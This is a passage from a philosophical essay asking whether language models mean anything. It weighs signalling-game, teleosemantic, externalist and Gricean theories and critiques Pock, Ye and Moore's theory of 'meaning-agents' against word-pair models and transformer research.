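Even if a state represents something, the system may have no way to discover that the state is wrong. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, gives the example of a report that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. A laboratory instrument might produce this sentence after a measurement, which staff can repeat and check against standards. A text-only model might produce it because such numbers are common in lead reports. The sentence has the same content in both cases, but only the laboratory can detect and correct a new error.

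A text-trained model benefits from corrections that people made before they wrote its training text, but not from any made since. If Spain moved its capital tomorrow, the model would go on outputting "Madrid" until someone retrained it or put the news in its prompt. Many current systems can search the web or run code, which lets them correct some kinds of errors. Reynolds predicts that each addition will help only with tasks that need it, and that people's ratings will make replies suit the conversation before they make them track the facts better. If the second prediction is right, post-training may select for tracking the world less often than Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument requires.

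Reynolds doesn't deny that a model without such routes can represent things, and there is no good reason to. Our edge-detecting cells still respond to the Kanizsa triangle after we learn that it is an illusion, and a castaway's beliefs about Madrid are still about Madrid when they are years out of date. The lack of such routes matters more to whether the model can know things than to whether its states are about them.

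Rhee, though, treats accepting correction as part of referring. Rhee replaces the idea of a single link between a word and a thing with a "referential profile", which includes descriptions, memories, perceptions, feelings, inferences and the ways people correct one another. A model can have some of this secondhand. For example, it can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas and use what people have written about each. But it has no memories of either city, so Rhee allows it at most a derivative form of reference.

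When a chatbot looks up a fact and corrects its answer, it is unclear whether the model alone represents the fact or the whole system does, including its search tool and stored notes. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave this question open. They took their conditions for representation from theories designed for animals, and they wonder whether artificial networks need a substantially different theory.

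## How have theories of meaning been extended beyond humans?

Philosophers wrote about what bees and monkeys mean long before chatbots existed. Their theories could not rely on the intentions Grice described, since hardly anyone thinks a bee wants other bees to recognise what it is trying to do. One way to build such a theory is to start with a situation simple enough to describe without assuming anything about minds, and see what we have to add before signals mean something. Another is to start with a theory of human meaning and remove the requirements that only people could meet.

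### A game with two signals

The standard simple signaling situation comes from David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. A sender sees the state of the world but can only send signals to a receiver, who can act but sees only the signals. Suppose fish are equally likely to be to the east or to the west. A lookout on a cliff sees where they are and can raise a red flag or a blue one. A rower who sees only the flag then rows east or west, and both eat if the rower finds the fish.

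The choice of which flag means east is arbitrary. Red for east and blue for west works perfectly if the rower responds accordingly, and so does the reverse. Lewis called each arrangement a signalling system. He used rational choice and common knowledge to explain how people keep to one: each does what is best given what the other will do, and both know this. In *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* (2012), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith writes that the resulting signs seem to have "at least rudimentary semantic properties".

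Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, measures the information in a signal by how much it changes the probabilities of the states. For a signal M, the average information about the state is

I(M) = Σ P(S|M) log₂ [P(S|M) / P(S)]

Here P(S) is the probability of a state before the signal, P(S|M) is its probability given the signal, and the sum covers every state. Before the lookout raises a flag, the probability that the fish are in the east is 0.5. If the red flag goes up only when they are there, it raises the probability to 1 and carries log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If the flag is right 90% of the time, it carries

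0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

So getting one flag in ten wrong loses almost half of the information.

The blue flag carries the same amount of information as the red one but shifts the probabilities the other way. Skyrms therefore represents the content of a signal as a list with an entry for each state. With east listed first, the 90% red flag has the content ⟨0.85, −2.32⟩ and the 90% blue flag has ⟨−2.32, 0.85⟩.

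### A convention that nobody intended

Skyrms replaces Lewis's rational players with players that know nothing and learn by trial and error. Imagine that the lookout has an urn for "fish in the east" and another for "fish in the west", each containing one red ball and one blue. The rower has an urn for each flag, containing one ball marked "row east" and one marked "row west". Each day goes like this:

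1. The fish turn up in the east, say.
2. The lookout draws a ball from the east urn. It is red, so the red flag goes up.
3. The rower draws a ball from the red-flag urn.
4. If it is marked "row east", they eat, and each puts the ball back with another of the same kind. Otherwise they just put the balls back.

After one such success, the chance that the lookout will use red for east rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and so does the chance that the rower will respond to red by rowing east. If the fish turn up in the west the next day, the two are more likely to succeed with the blue flag (25%) than with the red one (17%), so blue tends to become the signal for west.

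Mathematicians have proved that, with two equally likely states, players who learn in this way will reach one of the two signalling systems with probability 1. Luck in the early draws largely determines which one. Red may come to mean east even though neither player intended it to, or had a language in which to intend it. Skyrms therefore thinks that Grice's contrast between smoke and remarks was really between signs that do not depend on a convention and signs that do. Natural processes create the conventions, so on this view all meaning is natural.

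The result is fragile, however. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) considers large populations in which successful strategies spread. If the fish are in the west 90% of the time, a rower who ignores the flags and always rows west will eat on 90% of days. The lookout then has no reason to vary the flags, and a population can get stuck with these strategies. With three equally likely states, it can get stuck using one signal for two of them. A little random mutation sometimes helps a population escape.

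### Signals that are false

Signals can carry information without being useful. If red always goes with fish in the east and the rower always responds by rowing west, the flag still carries a full bit of information, but the rower misses the fish. Information alone also can't explain how a signal could be wrong. A red flag that is right 90% of the time makes it 90% likely that the fish are in the east, and that probability is still accurate on the days when they are in the west.

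In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) therefore add a second kind of content, functional content. A signal has functional content only if some selection process keeps the sender's and receiver's habits stable. Its content is the state or states in which those habits make both better off than they would be without signals.

They give the example of males that display to females. In one stable arrangement, a quarter of the males are of high quality. All of these males produce a costly display, as do a third of the others, so a displaying male is equally likely to be of high or low quality. The display's informational content rules out neither. But both sides gain only when the displaying male is of high quality, and this keeps the females responding. The display's functional content is therefore "high quality", and a low-quality male's display is false.

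The definition fails in some systems with costly signals, where both sides end up worse off than they would be with no signals at all. In these cases, it implies that the signals have no functional content. Shea and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing the arrangement with nearby alternatives instead.

### Bees and monkeys

Ruth Millikan had already connected meaning with selection in 1984, using the example of honeybees. A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances. The angle of the dance corresponds to the direction of the nectar relative to the sun, and its duration corresponds to the distance. Millikan calls the dancer the producer of the signal and the bees that follow the dance its consumers. Evolution kept the habits of both because bees that flew where the dances directed them often found nectar. On her account, a dance means what must be true for the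 flight to succeed in this way, which is that there is nectar where the dance directs the bees. If an experimenter has taken the nectar away, the dance is false.

This account also covers dances that no bee has performed before. Evolution preserved a general rule that connects angles and durations with places, so even a new angle has a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes how a new item can derive its function from the function of the mechanism that produced it. Any theory that covers language models needs a similar principle, because most of their sentences are new.

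Vervet monkeys' alarm calls show why a signal's consumers matter. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau describes how the monkeys run into trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. According to Papineau, the calls mean leopard, eagle and snake because these responses are appropriate to those predators. Suppose that a snake is nearby 1% of the time overall, but 10% of the time when a monkey gives the snake call. A snake is then ten times more likely than usual when the call is given, but nine calls out of ten are false alarms. On Millikan's theory, the call still means that there is a snake, because looking down has helped monkeys only when there was one.

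*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) argues that some representations describe and direct at once. The bee dance, for example, indicates where the nectar is and also sends other bees there. Animal signals of this kind may not divide neatly into statements and commands.

Millikan's theory has trouble with signals that are not cooperative. A low-quality male's display benefits him and harms the female, so we can't explain it by saying the two evolved to help each other. Some philosophers respond that a signal's consumers alone determine its content. Others object that too many things count as representations under the theory. The adrenal glands release adrenaline when an animal is in danger, the heart responds by beating faster, and evolution kept both because they worked together. Adrenaline would then seem to represent danger. Millikan's supporters can accept this, but then a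 chatbot could have meaning in their sense while having little in common with a human speaker.

### Removing the human parts from a theory

Cappelen and Dever take the second route in *Making AI Intelligible*. They think externalism is right about people, but that its existing versions include incidental features of human life, such as our habit of pointing at things. They identify these features and restate the theory in more general terms until it also fits machines, a method they call "anthropocentric abstraction".

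Suppose SmartCredit, Cappelen and Dever's imaginary loan program, classifies Lucie as high risk. SmartCredit has never taken part in a naming ceremony, and it lacks the intention that Kripke required of later speakers. But its developers trained it on past customers whom people had labelled as high or low risk, and adjusted it whenever its answers didn't match the labels. Cappelen and Dever propose that this training takes the place of the naming ceremony, so that the program's output expresses the property of being high risk.

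Suppose that the programmer, Pat, mistakenly labels three reliable customers as high risk. The output means "high risk" if its meaning depends on the property Pat intended to mark, but "high risk or one of these three people" if it depends on the property the labelled cases actually share. The first answer is more natural, but it brings back a human intention, though it is Pat's and not the program's.

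The scoring method can also make a difference. SmartCredit produces probabilities, and there are several ways to penalise a bad one. Suppose it gives a high-risk customer a 1% probability of being high risk, then gets worse and gives 0.1%. Under the Brier score, a common measure, the penalty rises from 1.960 to 1.996, or by less than 2%. Under the logarithmic score, it rises from 2 to 3. Programs trained on the same labels with different scoring methods might therefore make mistakes about different people, such as bitcoin speculators, and end up connected to slightly different properties.

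Cappelen and Dever choose between such options by asking which would give the program's users the most knowledge. They say the answer depends partly on what the users plan to do, including whether the bank lends to bitcoin speculators. So it seems a bank could change what its program's outputs mean just by changing its lending policy. That would be odd even for externalists, who usually explain a word's meaning by its history rather than by its readers' plans.

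A more general worry is that the abstraction may remove whatever made the original theory true. Cappelen and Dever recognize this danger, and say that it would be empty to conclude only that content depends on some relation to the environment, so we need a "sweet spot" between this and the human details. But it is hard to know when we have found it. The evidence for Kripke's theory was our confident judgements about what people refer to, and in people the naming, the intentions and the causal chain normally occur together. We have no equally firm judgements about machines from which we could work out which of the three are necessary for reference. For example, a kitchen scale adjusted against a brass kilogram also has outputs that a person corrected against a standard, but few of us have any opinion about whether it refers to anything.

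Cappelen and Dever describe a program that learns from labelled cases to detect cancer, then keeps adjusting its categories until it often disagrees with the original labels. It may have become better at detecting cancer, found a more useful medical category, or started tracking something of no interest. They admit that no simple application of Kripke's model will settle whether its outputs are still about cancer, and they point out that a human researcher's use of the word could drift in the same ways. But the researcher might at least intend to keep talking about the same disease, and the abstract version of the theory includes no substitute for that intention.

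### Grice for organisms

*On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors* (Bennett, 2023) gives a mathematical version of Grice's theory, which looks the hardest to extend. This version applies to any organism with experiences, feelings and preferences. Bennett's "symbols" are much like goals. Each consists of a set of situations, the decisions that count as correct in them, and rules that lead from the situations to the decisions. Organism A means a symbol by doing something if A has Grice's three intentions, with the first changed to the intention that organism B interpret the situation with a roughly equivalent symbol.

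Two symbols are roughly equivalent if the two organisms associate them with similar feelings, experiences and preferences. Bennett does not assume that organisms want to communicate. Each starts by trying to manipulate the other, but when both can recognise these attempts, they may benefit from cooperating, and signalling conventions can develop from that cooperation.

Bennett argues that the language models of 2023 "do not mean anything at all" because they have no feelings to motivate them. He adds that they learn inefficiently and miss what different cases have in common. For example, when he asked Bing Chat about a little-known person with several hobbies, its answer was that several people shared the name. Such failures are weak evidence about current models, but the argument about feelings doesn't depend on them.

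That argument is also weaker than it looks. Bennett allows that a reward function could stand in for feelings if we set aside conscious experience, and he describes organisms as learning their preferences from rewards. Post-training shapes a chatbot's preferences, if it has any, in a broadly similar way. Bennett could reply that such rewards are nothing like human feelings, but he also accepts that an organism with alien feelings could mean things we would never understand. So a machine seems to need feelings similar to ours for us to understand it, but not for it to mean something.

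### Who is the sender when a chatbot answers?

Skyrms also studied chains of signals, which seem to fit a text-trained model better than the lookout's role does, because the model has never seen the fish. Suppose the rower can't see the cliff, and a third person, who can see the flags but not the fish, lights a green or yellow lamp. If everyone does their part perfectly, the lamp carries a full bit about where the fish are, even though the person who lit it never saw them. If each signaller makes a random mistake 10% of the time, the lamp is right 82% of the time and carries about 0.32 bits.

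A language model could be a link of this kind between people who have been to Madrid and a user who hasn't. This is a good answer to the view that a system must observe the world before its signals can carry information about it. But in Skyrms's chain, all three players learn from whether the rower finds the fish, and pre-training gives a model no such feedback. Post-training is closer to the game, since a rater's approval often depends on whether an answer would help. Another difference is that the words a model receives already have a use, whereas the flags began with none.

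The producer and consumer in Millikan's theory could be the chatbot and its user, who have had only a few years to adapt to each other, or two parts of the same model. When earlier layers encode a taxi's position and later layers use it to choose a turn, training has adjusted both sets of layers together, so the state between them may have a selected function even if nobody reads the output.

Cappelen and Dever's treatment of "high risk" is harder to apply to language models, because nobody labels the text in pre-training. The only correct answer is the next token, so applying the treatment literally would connect the model's states to tokens. For names, Cappelen and Dever can rely on the dominant causal source instead. But they wrote in 2021, when they could describe AI systems as largely single-purpose tools. A chatbot has no single purpose we could use to work out which interpretation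 of its words gives its users the most knowledge.

| Theory | Sender | Receiver | Success | Does a chatbot's output have meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling games (Skyrms) | The model, as a link in a chain | The user | The user acts as if they had seen the facts | It carries information; more than that depends on feedback from success |
| Millikan | The model, or its earlier layers | The user, or the later layers | The response works in the way that explains why selection kept the signal | Yes, if training or use has selected for it |
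| Cappelen and Dever | The model, connected to things by its training | Whoever interprets the output | The interpreter gains knowledge | Yes |
| Bennett | A system moved by feelings | A system with similar feelings | The receiver recognises what the sender intends | No, for models of 2023 |

The first two theories require a receiver, though it can be another part of the same system. In 2023, Pock, Ye and Moore proposed a theory of "meaning-agents" that starts instead with a single system, for which one experience picks out another.

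## What is the theory of meaning-agents?

Researchers who try to make language models fair or truthful usually assume that a model can mean something by a word like "fair". In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) try to explain how it could. They presented their theory as a poster at a workshop on AI and moral philosophy. The paper is short, so it defines most of its terms in a sentence or two.

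They wanted the theory to be general in two ways. It had to cover people, animals, machines and whole societies, because they thought relying on intuitions about people had made it harder to understand AI systems in their own right. It also had to cover all experience, not only language, so that the smell of smoke and the word "fire" would have meaning in the same basic sense. Grice had distinguished two senses of "mean" for such cases.

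Pock and colleagues describe what all meaning-agents have in common. They do not try to explain how a brain or a computer makes one experience pick out another.

### From a bare "this" to a sign

Suppose Nora, who has never seen a date, finds one on a plate. It is brown, wrinkled and sticky, but according to Pock and colleagues (whose own example is a table), she at first grasps only that something is there, a "this". They call this kind of experience abstract because it has no content of its own.

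The idea comes from the first chapter of Hegel's *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807). Hegel called our knowledge of what we see and hear at a given moment "the abstractest and the poorest kind of truth" because we learn from it only that something exists, though it seems to be the richest knowledge we have. If I write down "Now it is night" and read the note at noon, it is no longer true. If I say "Here is a tree" and turn round, I may be facing a house. "Now", "here" and "this" apply equally well to any time, place or thing, so they can't pick out the particular one I had in mind.

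Hegel's argument concerns what we can know or say with a bare "this", and is not evidence about what people notice first. Nora can presumably see at once that the date is brown. But the theory may need only a weaker assumption, that an experience gets its meaning from its relations to other experiences, whatever it is like in itself. This assumption is enough to keep out of the theory qualia, the supposedly private qualities of experience, such as the redness of an apple as it appears to one person.

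Nora eats a date and finds it sweet. The next time she sees one, the sight brings the sweetness to mind. The sight is now a sign, the taste is its object, and the relation between them is a signification. "Object" here means the experience that the sign picks out, not the fruit.

Later her father says "date" as he passes the plate, and the sound of the word becomes a sign of both the sight and the taste. The sight is then both a sign and the object of another sign. So the theory contains only experiences and the significations between them, and we could draw everything that dates mean to Nora as dots joined by arrows.

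### How a concept connects a sign to its object

A loud noise signifies a possible threat to an animal, and a name signifies a person to someone who knows the name. Pock and colleagues count both as significations, but the noise works through an automatic bodily response and the name through language. They explain the difference by context, an arrangement outside the individual that gives structure to experience. The animal's context is its evolutionary biology. The name's context is what Wittgenstein called a language-game, which they define as a set of conventions for using language in a certain setting.

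Nora is not born with the conventions of English, so she has to take them in. A concept is a context that an individual has internalised in this way. The central maxim of the theory is "The concept makes possible the signification of the object by the sign." One example on the poster by Pock and colleagues shows what the maxim means in practice:

| Sign | Concept | Object |
|---|---|---|
| "I have a date" | Fruit | A date |
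| "I have a date" | Romance | A romantic engagement, excitement |
| "I have a date" | Time | A day, month and year |

The same sign picks out different objects through different concepts. Another example is "states' rights", which can pick out a legal theory or, for someone whose concept is resistance to desegregation, fear and indignation. The poster gives "an actual date" as the object in the first row, although the paper says objects are experiences. This small slip suggests how hard it is to explain what words mean without mentioning the things they are about.

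To apply the theory to a new case, we look first for one experience that picks out another, then for the arrangement that taught or built the agent to connect them, and finally for whatever in the agent preserves that arrangement. The last step is hardest when the agent has several concepts that would fit. Nora knows all three uses of "date", so something has to determine which applies when a friend says "I have a date". Pock and colleagues say that she prioritises a context, and that she can do this because of intentionality, the mind's capacity to be directed at something. For people, then, the theory also depends on something close to the intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye relied on.

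The paper's second definition of a concept is everything an experience signifies, together with everything that signifies it. Nora's concept of a date would then include the sight, the sweetness and the word. Pock and colleagues argue that the two definitions agree, because someone who internalises a context tries to copy its structure, and the copy consists of significations.

The two definitions of a concept don't seem to be quite the same. "Fruit" in the table is a way of connecting many signs with many objects, whereas Nora's concept of a date is the set of connections that one experience has. The second definition could also make the maxim circular, since the concept that makes a signification possible would partly consist of that signification. The best way to avoid this is probably to spread the process over time, so that significations Nora already has make new ones possible, and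 the earliest come directly from a context such as her biology, as with the animal and the noise.

### Concretization and inscription

Concretization is the process by which an object gains significations. Pock and colleagues call each gain a determination, and the more determinations an experience has, the more concrete it is. Nora's first glimpse of the date was abstract. Her experience of a date became much more concrete after she tasted one, learned the word and heard that dates grow on palm trees.

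A determination can create a concept or adjust an existing one. When Nora first hears the word "date", she may connect it only with the fruit on that plate. Later she extends it to all dates, but the first connection still holds in its original context, so "pass me the date" can refer to the one on the plate.

Inscription is the process by which an agent's meanings enter the shared world. Nora speaks, draws, or sticks a label marked "dates" on a jar. Pock and colleagues say that her experiences do not simply transfer to the world when she does this. They propose instead a "postulate of inscription": if no other social or material forces interfere, the relations among the things an agent produces correspond to the relations among the agent's experiences. If a and b are two of Nora's experiences, and f(a) and f(b) are the things she produces to match them, then

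if a is related to b, f(a) is related to f(b) in a corresponding way.

Nora connects the word with the fruit, and in the kitchen the label is now attached to the jar of fruit. The label also has properties that correspond to nothing in her mind, such as its exact position and the chemistry of its ink. Anything material has a complete set of properties, so the physical world determines whatever the agent left unspecified.

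Pock and colleagues argue for the postulate on the grounds that communication is possible and depends on inscription, so inscription must preserve something. This shows that what people produce must carry some trace of what they had in mind, but the trace might be much looser than a correspondence of relations. Slips of the tongue are also a difficulty. The quiz contestant who was thinking of cats but said "rats" produced a sentence that did not match the thought, even though nothing outside the contestant interfered. Pock and colleagues could count the slip as interference, but if they count every mismatch that way, no case could conflict with the postulate.

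The two processes form a cycle, because what one person inscribes becomes part of the context in which others learn. The poster's example is American propaganda in the Second World War. Propaganda posters and speeches repeatedly connected the word "Japanese" with "enemy" and "attacker". People internalised this connection and reproduced it in what they said and did, which taught it to others. The philosopher Ian Hacking had described a similar "looping effect", in which the categories that people invent change the people placed in them.

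### How a child learns "fairness"

Fairness can't be seen or touched, so it isn't obvious what a child's word "fairness" could refer to. Pock and colleagues call fairness a social object. Each member of a society experiences only some aspects of a thing, and the social object is the sum of the determinations the thing has for all of them.

They model society as a single meaning-agent, the social totality, to say whose object this is. They claim only that the model is useful, not that such an agent really exists. The contexts in which individuals learn are the concepts of this larger agent. English, for example, is a context for Nora and a concept of the social totality. The totality has many concepts, which often conflict. In one society, "fair" may suggest equal shares to some people, shares in proportion to work to others, and larger shares for the elderly to still others. All of this belongs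 to the social object, so understanding fairness means understanding the people and the history behind each use.

A child begins to learn the word "fair" by picking up norms of behaviour. The child soon connects effort with fair reward, so that if one child tidies the room while another plays, the first seems to deserve the sweet. The child also connects the word with other ideas, such as taking turns. By shouting "That's unfair!", the child points out a broken norm and invokes everything they have come to connect with fairness. The child's words and actions, and any misunderstandings behind them, then affect what fairness is for other people.

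Differences between cultures fit this account well. *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello, 2015) compares how children in three societies shared rewards they had earned together. Children from a modern Western society divided the rewards exactly in proportion to each child's contribution, while children from an African herding society governed by elders did not take contributions into account.

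Research on infants fits less well with the claim that fairness begins as a social structure. Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025), in *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*, review experiments that rely on infants' tendency to look longer at unexpected events. Infants look longer when somebody divides things unequally between two recipients, but not when an experimenter reveals existing unequal shares. Toddlers expect rewards to match effort, at least if the person giving the rewards knows who did the work. Surian and colleagues suggest that children may start with a core concept of justice, though other psychologists explain the same results by early experience.

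The theory could accommodate an inborn sense of fairness, because its contexts include biology. Some of the connections would then come from evolution and the rest from society. But Pock and colleagues describe fairness as beginning as a social object. That would no longer be true, and it would be harder to treat the social totality as the source of what the child means.

There is also evidence that children acquire the connections gradually. Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026), in *No Fair!*, asked 62 four-year-olds to judge various kinds of bad behaviour. The children thought that giving someone less than they had earned was about as serious as breaking a convention, and less serious than a typical moral wrong. Yucel and others had earlier found that children judge unequal sharing more like a moral wrong when its harm is made obvious. In the theory's terms, a four-year-old's fairness may have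 a determination linking it with effort but only a weak one linking it with harm.

### Hamlet and King Arthur

If the objects of signs are experiences, words do not need referents outside experience, which removes an old difficulty about fiction. "Hamlet" seems to refer to somebody, but no such prince existed. Some philosophers say that he exists in another possible world, but countless possible princes match everything in the play and differ in what it leaves out, and there seems to be no principled way to choose among them. Others, following Alexius Meinong, say that Hamlet is an object that has properties without existing. Pock and colleagues need neither answer, because for them "Hamlet" picks out experiences, such as those of reading the speeches or watching an actor hold a skull.

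They also avoid the dispute about whether ordinary names work by description. As Kripke explains in *Vacuous Names and Fictional Entities*, John Stuart Mill thought a name simply refers to its bearer, while Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held the description theory that Kripke rejected. If names pick out experiences, they have no bearer to tag or describe.

The emphasis on context helps with another puzzle. In *Fictional Entities*, Thomasson asks how Hamlet could be born to Gertrude if Shakespeare created him. Pock and colleagues could answer that "Hamlet" is connected with Gertrude in the context of the story and with Shakespeare in the context of literary history, much as "date" is connected with both palm trees and calendars.

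But a theory of names also has to explain why "Hamlet never existed" is true and "Shakespeare never existed" is false. Both names pick out plenty of experiences, and most people know both men only from books and performances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictional Entities* (2018) gives the example of King Arthur, whom people took for a real British leader until they discovered that he was a figure of legend. They learned that no such king lay behind the experiences connected with "Arthur", which is more than a new fact about how those experiences fit together.

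### Truth without a shared referent

Pock and colleagues accept a surprising consequence of their view, that "we are not referring to the same 'real' objects when we communicate". Nora and her father can still talk about dates because the relations among her experiences correspond to the relations among his. Both associate the word with the sweetness and the palm tree, so when he asks for a date, she passes him one.

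The theory could easily turn into what Wittgenstein called a private language, whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know, so nobody else can understand them. In his best-known illustration, each person has a box that no one else can look into, and everyone calls what is in their own box a "beetle". The *New Statesman* points out that one box could contain a coin and another could be empty without changing how anyone uses the word. Pock and colleagues can accept this, since they give experiences no inner content. They focus on how the word connects with everything else, and other people can share those connections.

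Their other source is the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a translator hearing an unknown language for the first time. A rabbit runs past and a local says "Gavagai". The translator later asks "Gavagai?" and finds that people say yes when there is a rabbit and no when there is an owl. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that "undetached rabbit-part" fits all the same evidence, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part still attached to it, such as an ear. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which of these the word refers to.

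He did not think this made communication impossible or truth meaningless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he judged communication by whether conversation goes smoothly and people can predict one another's reactions. He also showed how a sentence could keep its overall significance while its parts changed their reference. Suppose "Fido" refers to the universe except Fido, and "is barking" applies to the universe except a thing exactly when that thing is barking. The two changes cancel out, so "Fido is barking" is still true exactly when the dog is barking.

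This gives Pock and colleagues a way to have truth without fixed referents, but Quine could rely on shared stimulation, which relations among experiences do not supply. When his translator and the local see the same rabbit, similar patterns of light reach their eyes. These stimulations connect whole sentences to the world even if they do not settle what each word refers to. Without some such connection, too many different things could match the same pattern of relations, as the colour words and the Spanish towns did.

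The lack of a connection is most obvious when somebody makes a mistake. If Nora sincerely says that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, her sentence corresponds to the relations in her own mind, so the postulate of inscription can't explain what is wrong with it. Pock and colleagues might say that her sentence conflicts with the social totality, where "capital of Spain" is associated with "Madrid". This explains Nora's mistake, but not the mistake of the people who believed in King Arthur, since they agreed with everyone around them and were still wrong.

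The paper contains the beginnings of a better answer. A context consists partly of real things and the relations between them, and people try to copy its structure when they form concepts. An error could then be a bad copy. But a bad copy of Barcelona may be a good copy of Madrid, so something has to make it a copy of one city rather than the other. Kripke would appeal to the history of the name, and Millikan, whom Pock and colleagues cite, to the function of the state. The theory could include either, but it would then depend on a link between signs and particular things in the world, which Pock and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

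## Does that theory show that language models mean things?

Pock and colleagues match each part of their theory to a part of a language model and conclude that models are meaning-agents. Nobody seems to have published a reply to the theory yet.

### From prompt to next token

Pock and colleagues treat a model as a function f that takes a sequence of tokens and returns one token:

f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = ŷ

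The sequence is the sign, and the token ŷ is its object. The model's concepts are clusters of features that it has learned from which tokens occur together. One example on the poster by Pock and colleagues is the prompt "the chicken crossed the", which works like this:

1. The prompt is the sign.
2. It activates a concept, in this case the popular joke.
3. Through that concept, it picks out an object, the token "road".
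4. The software adds "road" to the text, which is inscription.

When f runs again, the sign is "the chicken crossed the road", so the earlier object is now part of a sign.

Concretization happens during training. Suppose the model reaches these words in a training text and gives "road" a probability of 0.10, which is an error of 2.30. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that the probability rises to, say, 0.12 and the error falls to 2.12. Many such adjustments connect the prompt with "road", much as tasting dates connected their look with sweetness for Nora. Nora can also learn while she talks, but a model's weights stay fixed while it generates text. Pock and colleagues note that training and text generation are still connected when developers train models on text that other models wrote.

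All the objects in this scheme are tokens. As the poster puts it, "Models' objects are our signs." The prompt picks out the word "road", but nothing in the mapping connects that word with roads. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that any beliefs a model had would be about tokens, so they could accept almost all of this description and deny only that it describes meaning.

The mapping also makes slips impossible. Nora may write "dates" on a jar of figs by accident, because what she has in mind and what she writes are different things. For the model, the object and the inscription are the same token, so the postulate of inscription is only trivially true of models. The definition of f even includes the software's random choice, so if the software happens to draw "carpet", the object was "carpet".

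### Meaning without a unified mind

The argument that these relations amount to meaning is mostly in an appendix. Pock and colleagues want to stop asking whether models have mental states and ask instead, "Do models have sign-object relations?" Given the mapping, the answer is obviously yes. They realise that it would prove nothing to define meaning so that models qualify, so they also argue that meaning doesn't need the kind of mind that Grice's theory assumes. The argument goes roughly as follows:

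1. On Grice's account, a speaker has to anticipate what a hearer will recognise.
2. A mind with intentions does this in a unified way, with one coherent idea of how the hearer will take the words.
3. But a system could model a hearer without this unity, by treating several incompatible interpretations as possible at once.
4. Language models simulate people fairly well, though they lack this unity.
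5. So a system without a unified, intentional mind can mean things.

For example, after "I have a date", a model can give some probability to continuations about fruit, romance and calendars. Pock and colleagues compare this to a machine that explores every possible meaning at once and abandons paths as it goes. They even think unity would make it harder to learn what words mean to a whole society, because those meanings conflict.

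The third and fourth steps are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Grice required a speaker to *intend* an effect on the hearer, and predicting an effect is not enough. A market researcher may predict that a slogan will strike some customers as funny and others as rude without saying anything to any of them. In *The Outputs of LLMs are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye start from the premise that literal meaning needs intentions, so they could accept everything in the appendix about modelling hearers.

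Having sign-object relations does not make something an agent either. Picca (2025), in *Not Minds, but Signs*, also describes language models in terms of signs, but does so to avoid treating them as minds. On that account, models mainly recombine pieces of language and put them into new contexts.

Pock and colleagues concede that models are not *intentional* meaning-agents, so they are not claiming that a chatbot means something by its words in Grice's sense. They claim that there is a more basic kind of meaning, which models share with people, animals and societies. We can judge how strong this claim is by asking what else would have this kind of meaning.

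### A table of word pairs

Suppose we count which word follows which in a very short text: "the chicken crossed the road and the dog crossed the road and the fox crossed the field". "The" occurs six times, followed twice by "road" and once each by "chicken", "dog", "fox" and "field". A simple program can use these counts to continue a prompt by looking only at the prompt's last word. Given "the chicken crossed the", it outputs "road" with probability 1/3 and "chicken" with probability 1/6.

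Hardly anyone would say that this program means anything. Yet every part of the theory seems to apply to it:

| Part of the theory | Word-pair program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | The last word of the prompt | The whole prompt |
| Object | The next word | The next token |
| Concept | The counts for a word | Clusters of learned features |
| Concretization | Adding one to a count | Adjusting the weights |
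| Inscription | Outputting the word | Outputting the token |

On the theory's second definition, the concept of an experience is everything it signifies together with everything that signifies it. A row of counts lists exactly these things, so it is a concept by that definition.

Pock and colleagues could insist on their other definition, on which a concept is an internalised context that comes between the sign and the object. A table has nothing in between. However, a neural network can have something in between and still do no more than the table does. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a transformer with no layers at all:

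T = W_U W_E

W_E turns the current token into a vector, and W_U turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. Since this network can't use any earlier words, it can at best approximate the frequencies of word pairs. It still learns by adjusting weights, and it can give similar vectors to words with similar continuations. If clusters of learned features are enough for concepts, this network has concepts.

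The theory's maxim suggests a stricter test. The phrase "I have a date" can pick out different objects through different concepts, so perhaps a meaning-agent must be able to connect one sign with different objects in different contexts. The word-pair program can't do this, because it gives "date" the same continuations in a recipe as in a love story, but larger transformers can do it using attention.

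This is the most promising way to exclude the program, but it doesn't provide a sharp boundary, because a table of longer sequences can distinguish some contexts too. If we count what follows "crossed the" in the text about the chicken, "road" gets a probability of 2/3 and "chicken" gets zero.

Real models go through something like this progression. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models taken during training. Early on, a model's word probabilities matched how common the words were. Later they most closely matched the frequencies of word pairs, then those of longer and longer sequences. Three simple measures explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities: how common a word is, how often it follows the words just before it, and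 how similar its meaning is to that of the words around it. The unexplained variation may still matter a great deal, since a single unexpected word can decide whether an answer is right.

Trained models also still use word-pair statistics. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched trained models for small parts that could predict the next token from the current one alone. In a model with a billion parameters, a part with only 0.17% of the parameters, not counting those that encode tokens, closely matched word-pair predictions (a correlation of 0.96). Removing such parts made the full models' predictions drastically worse.

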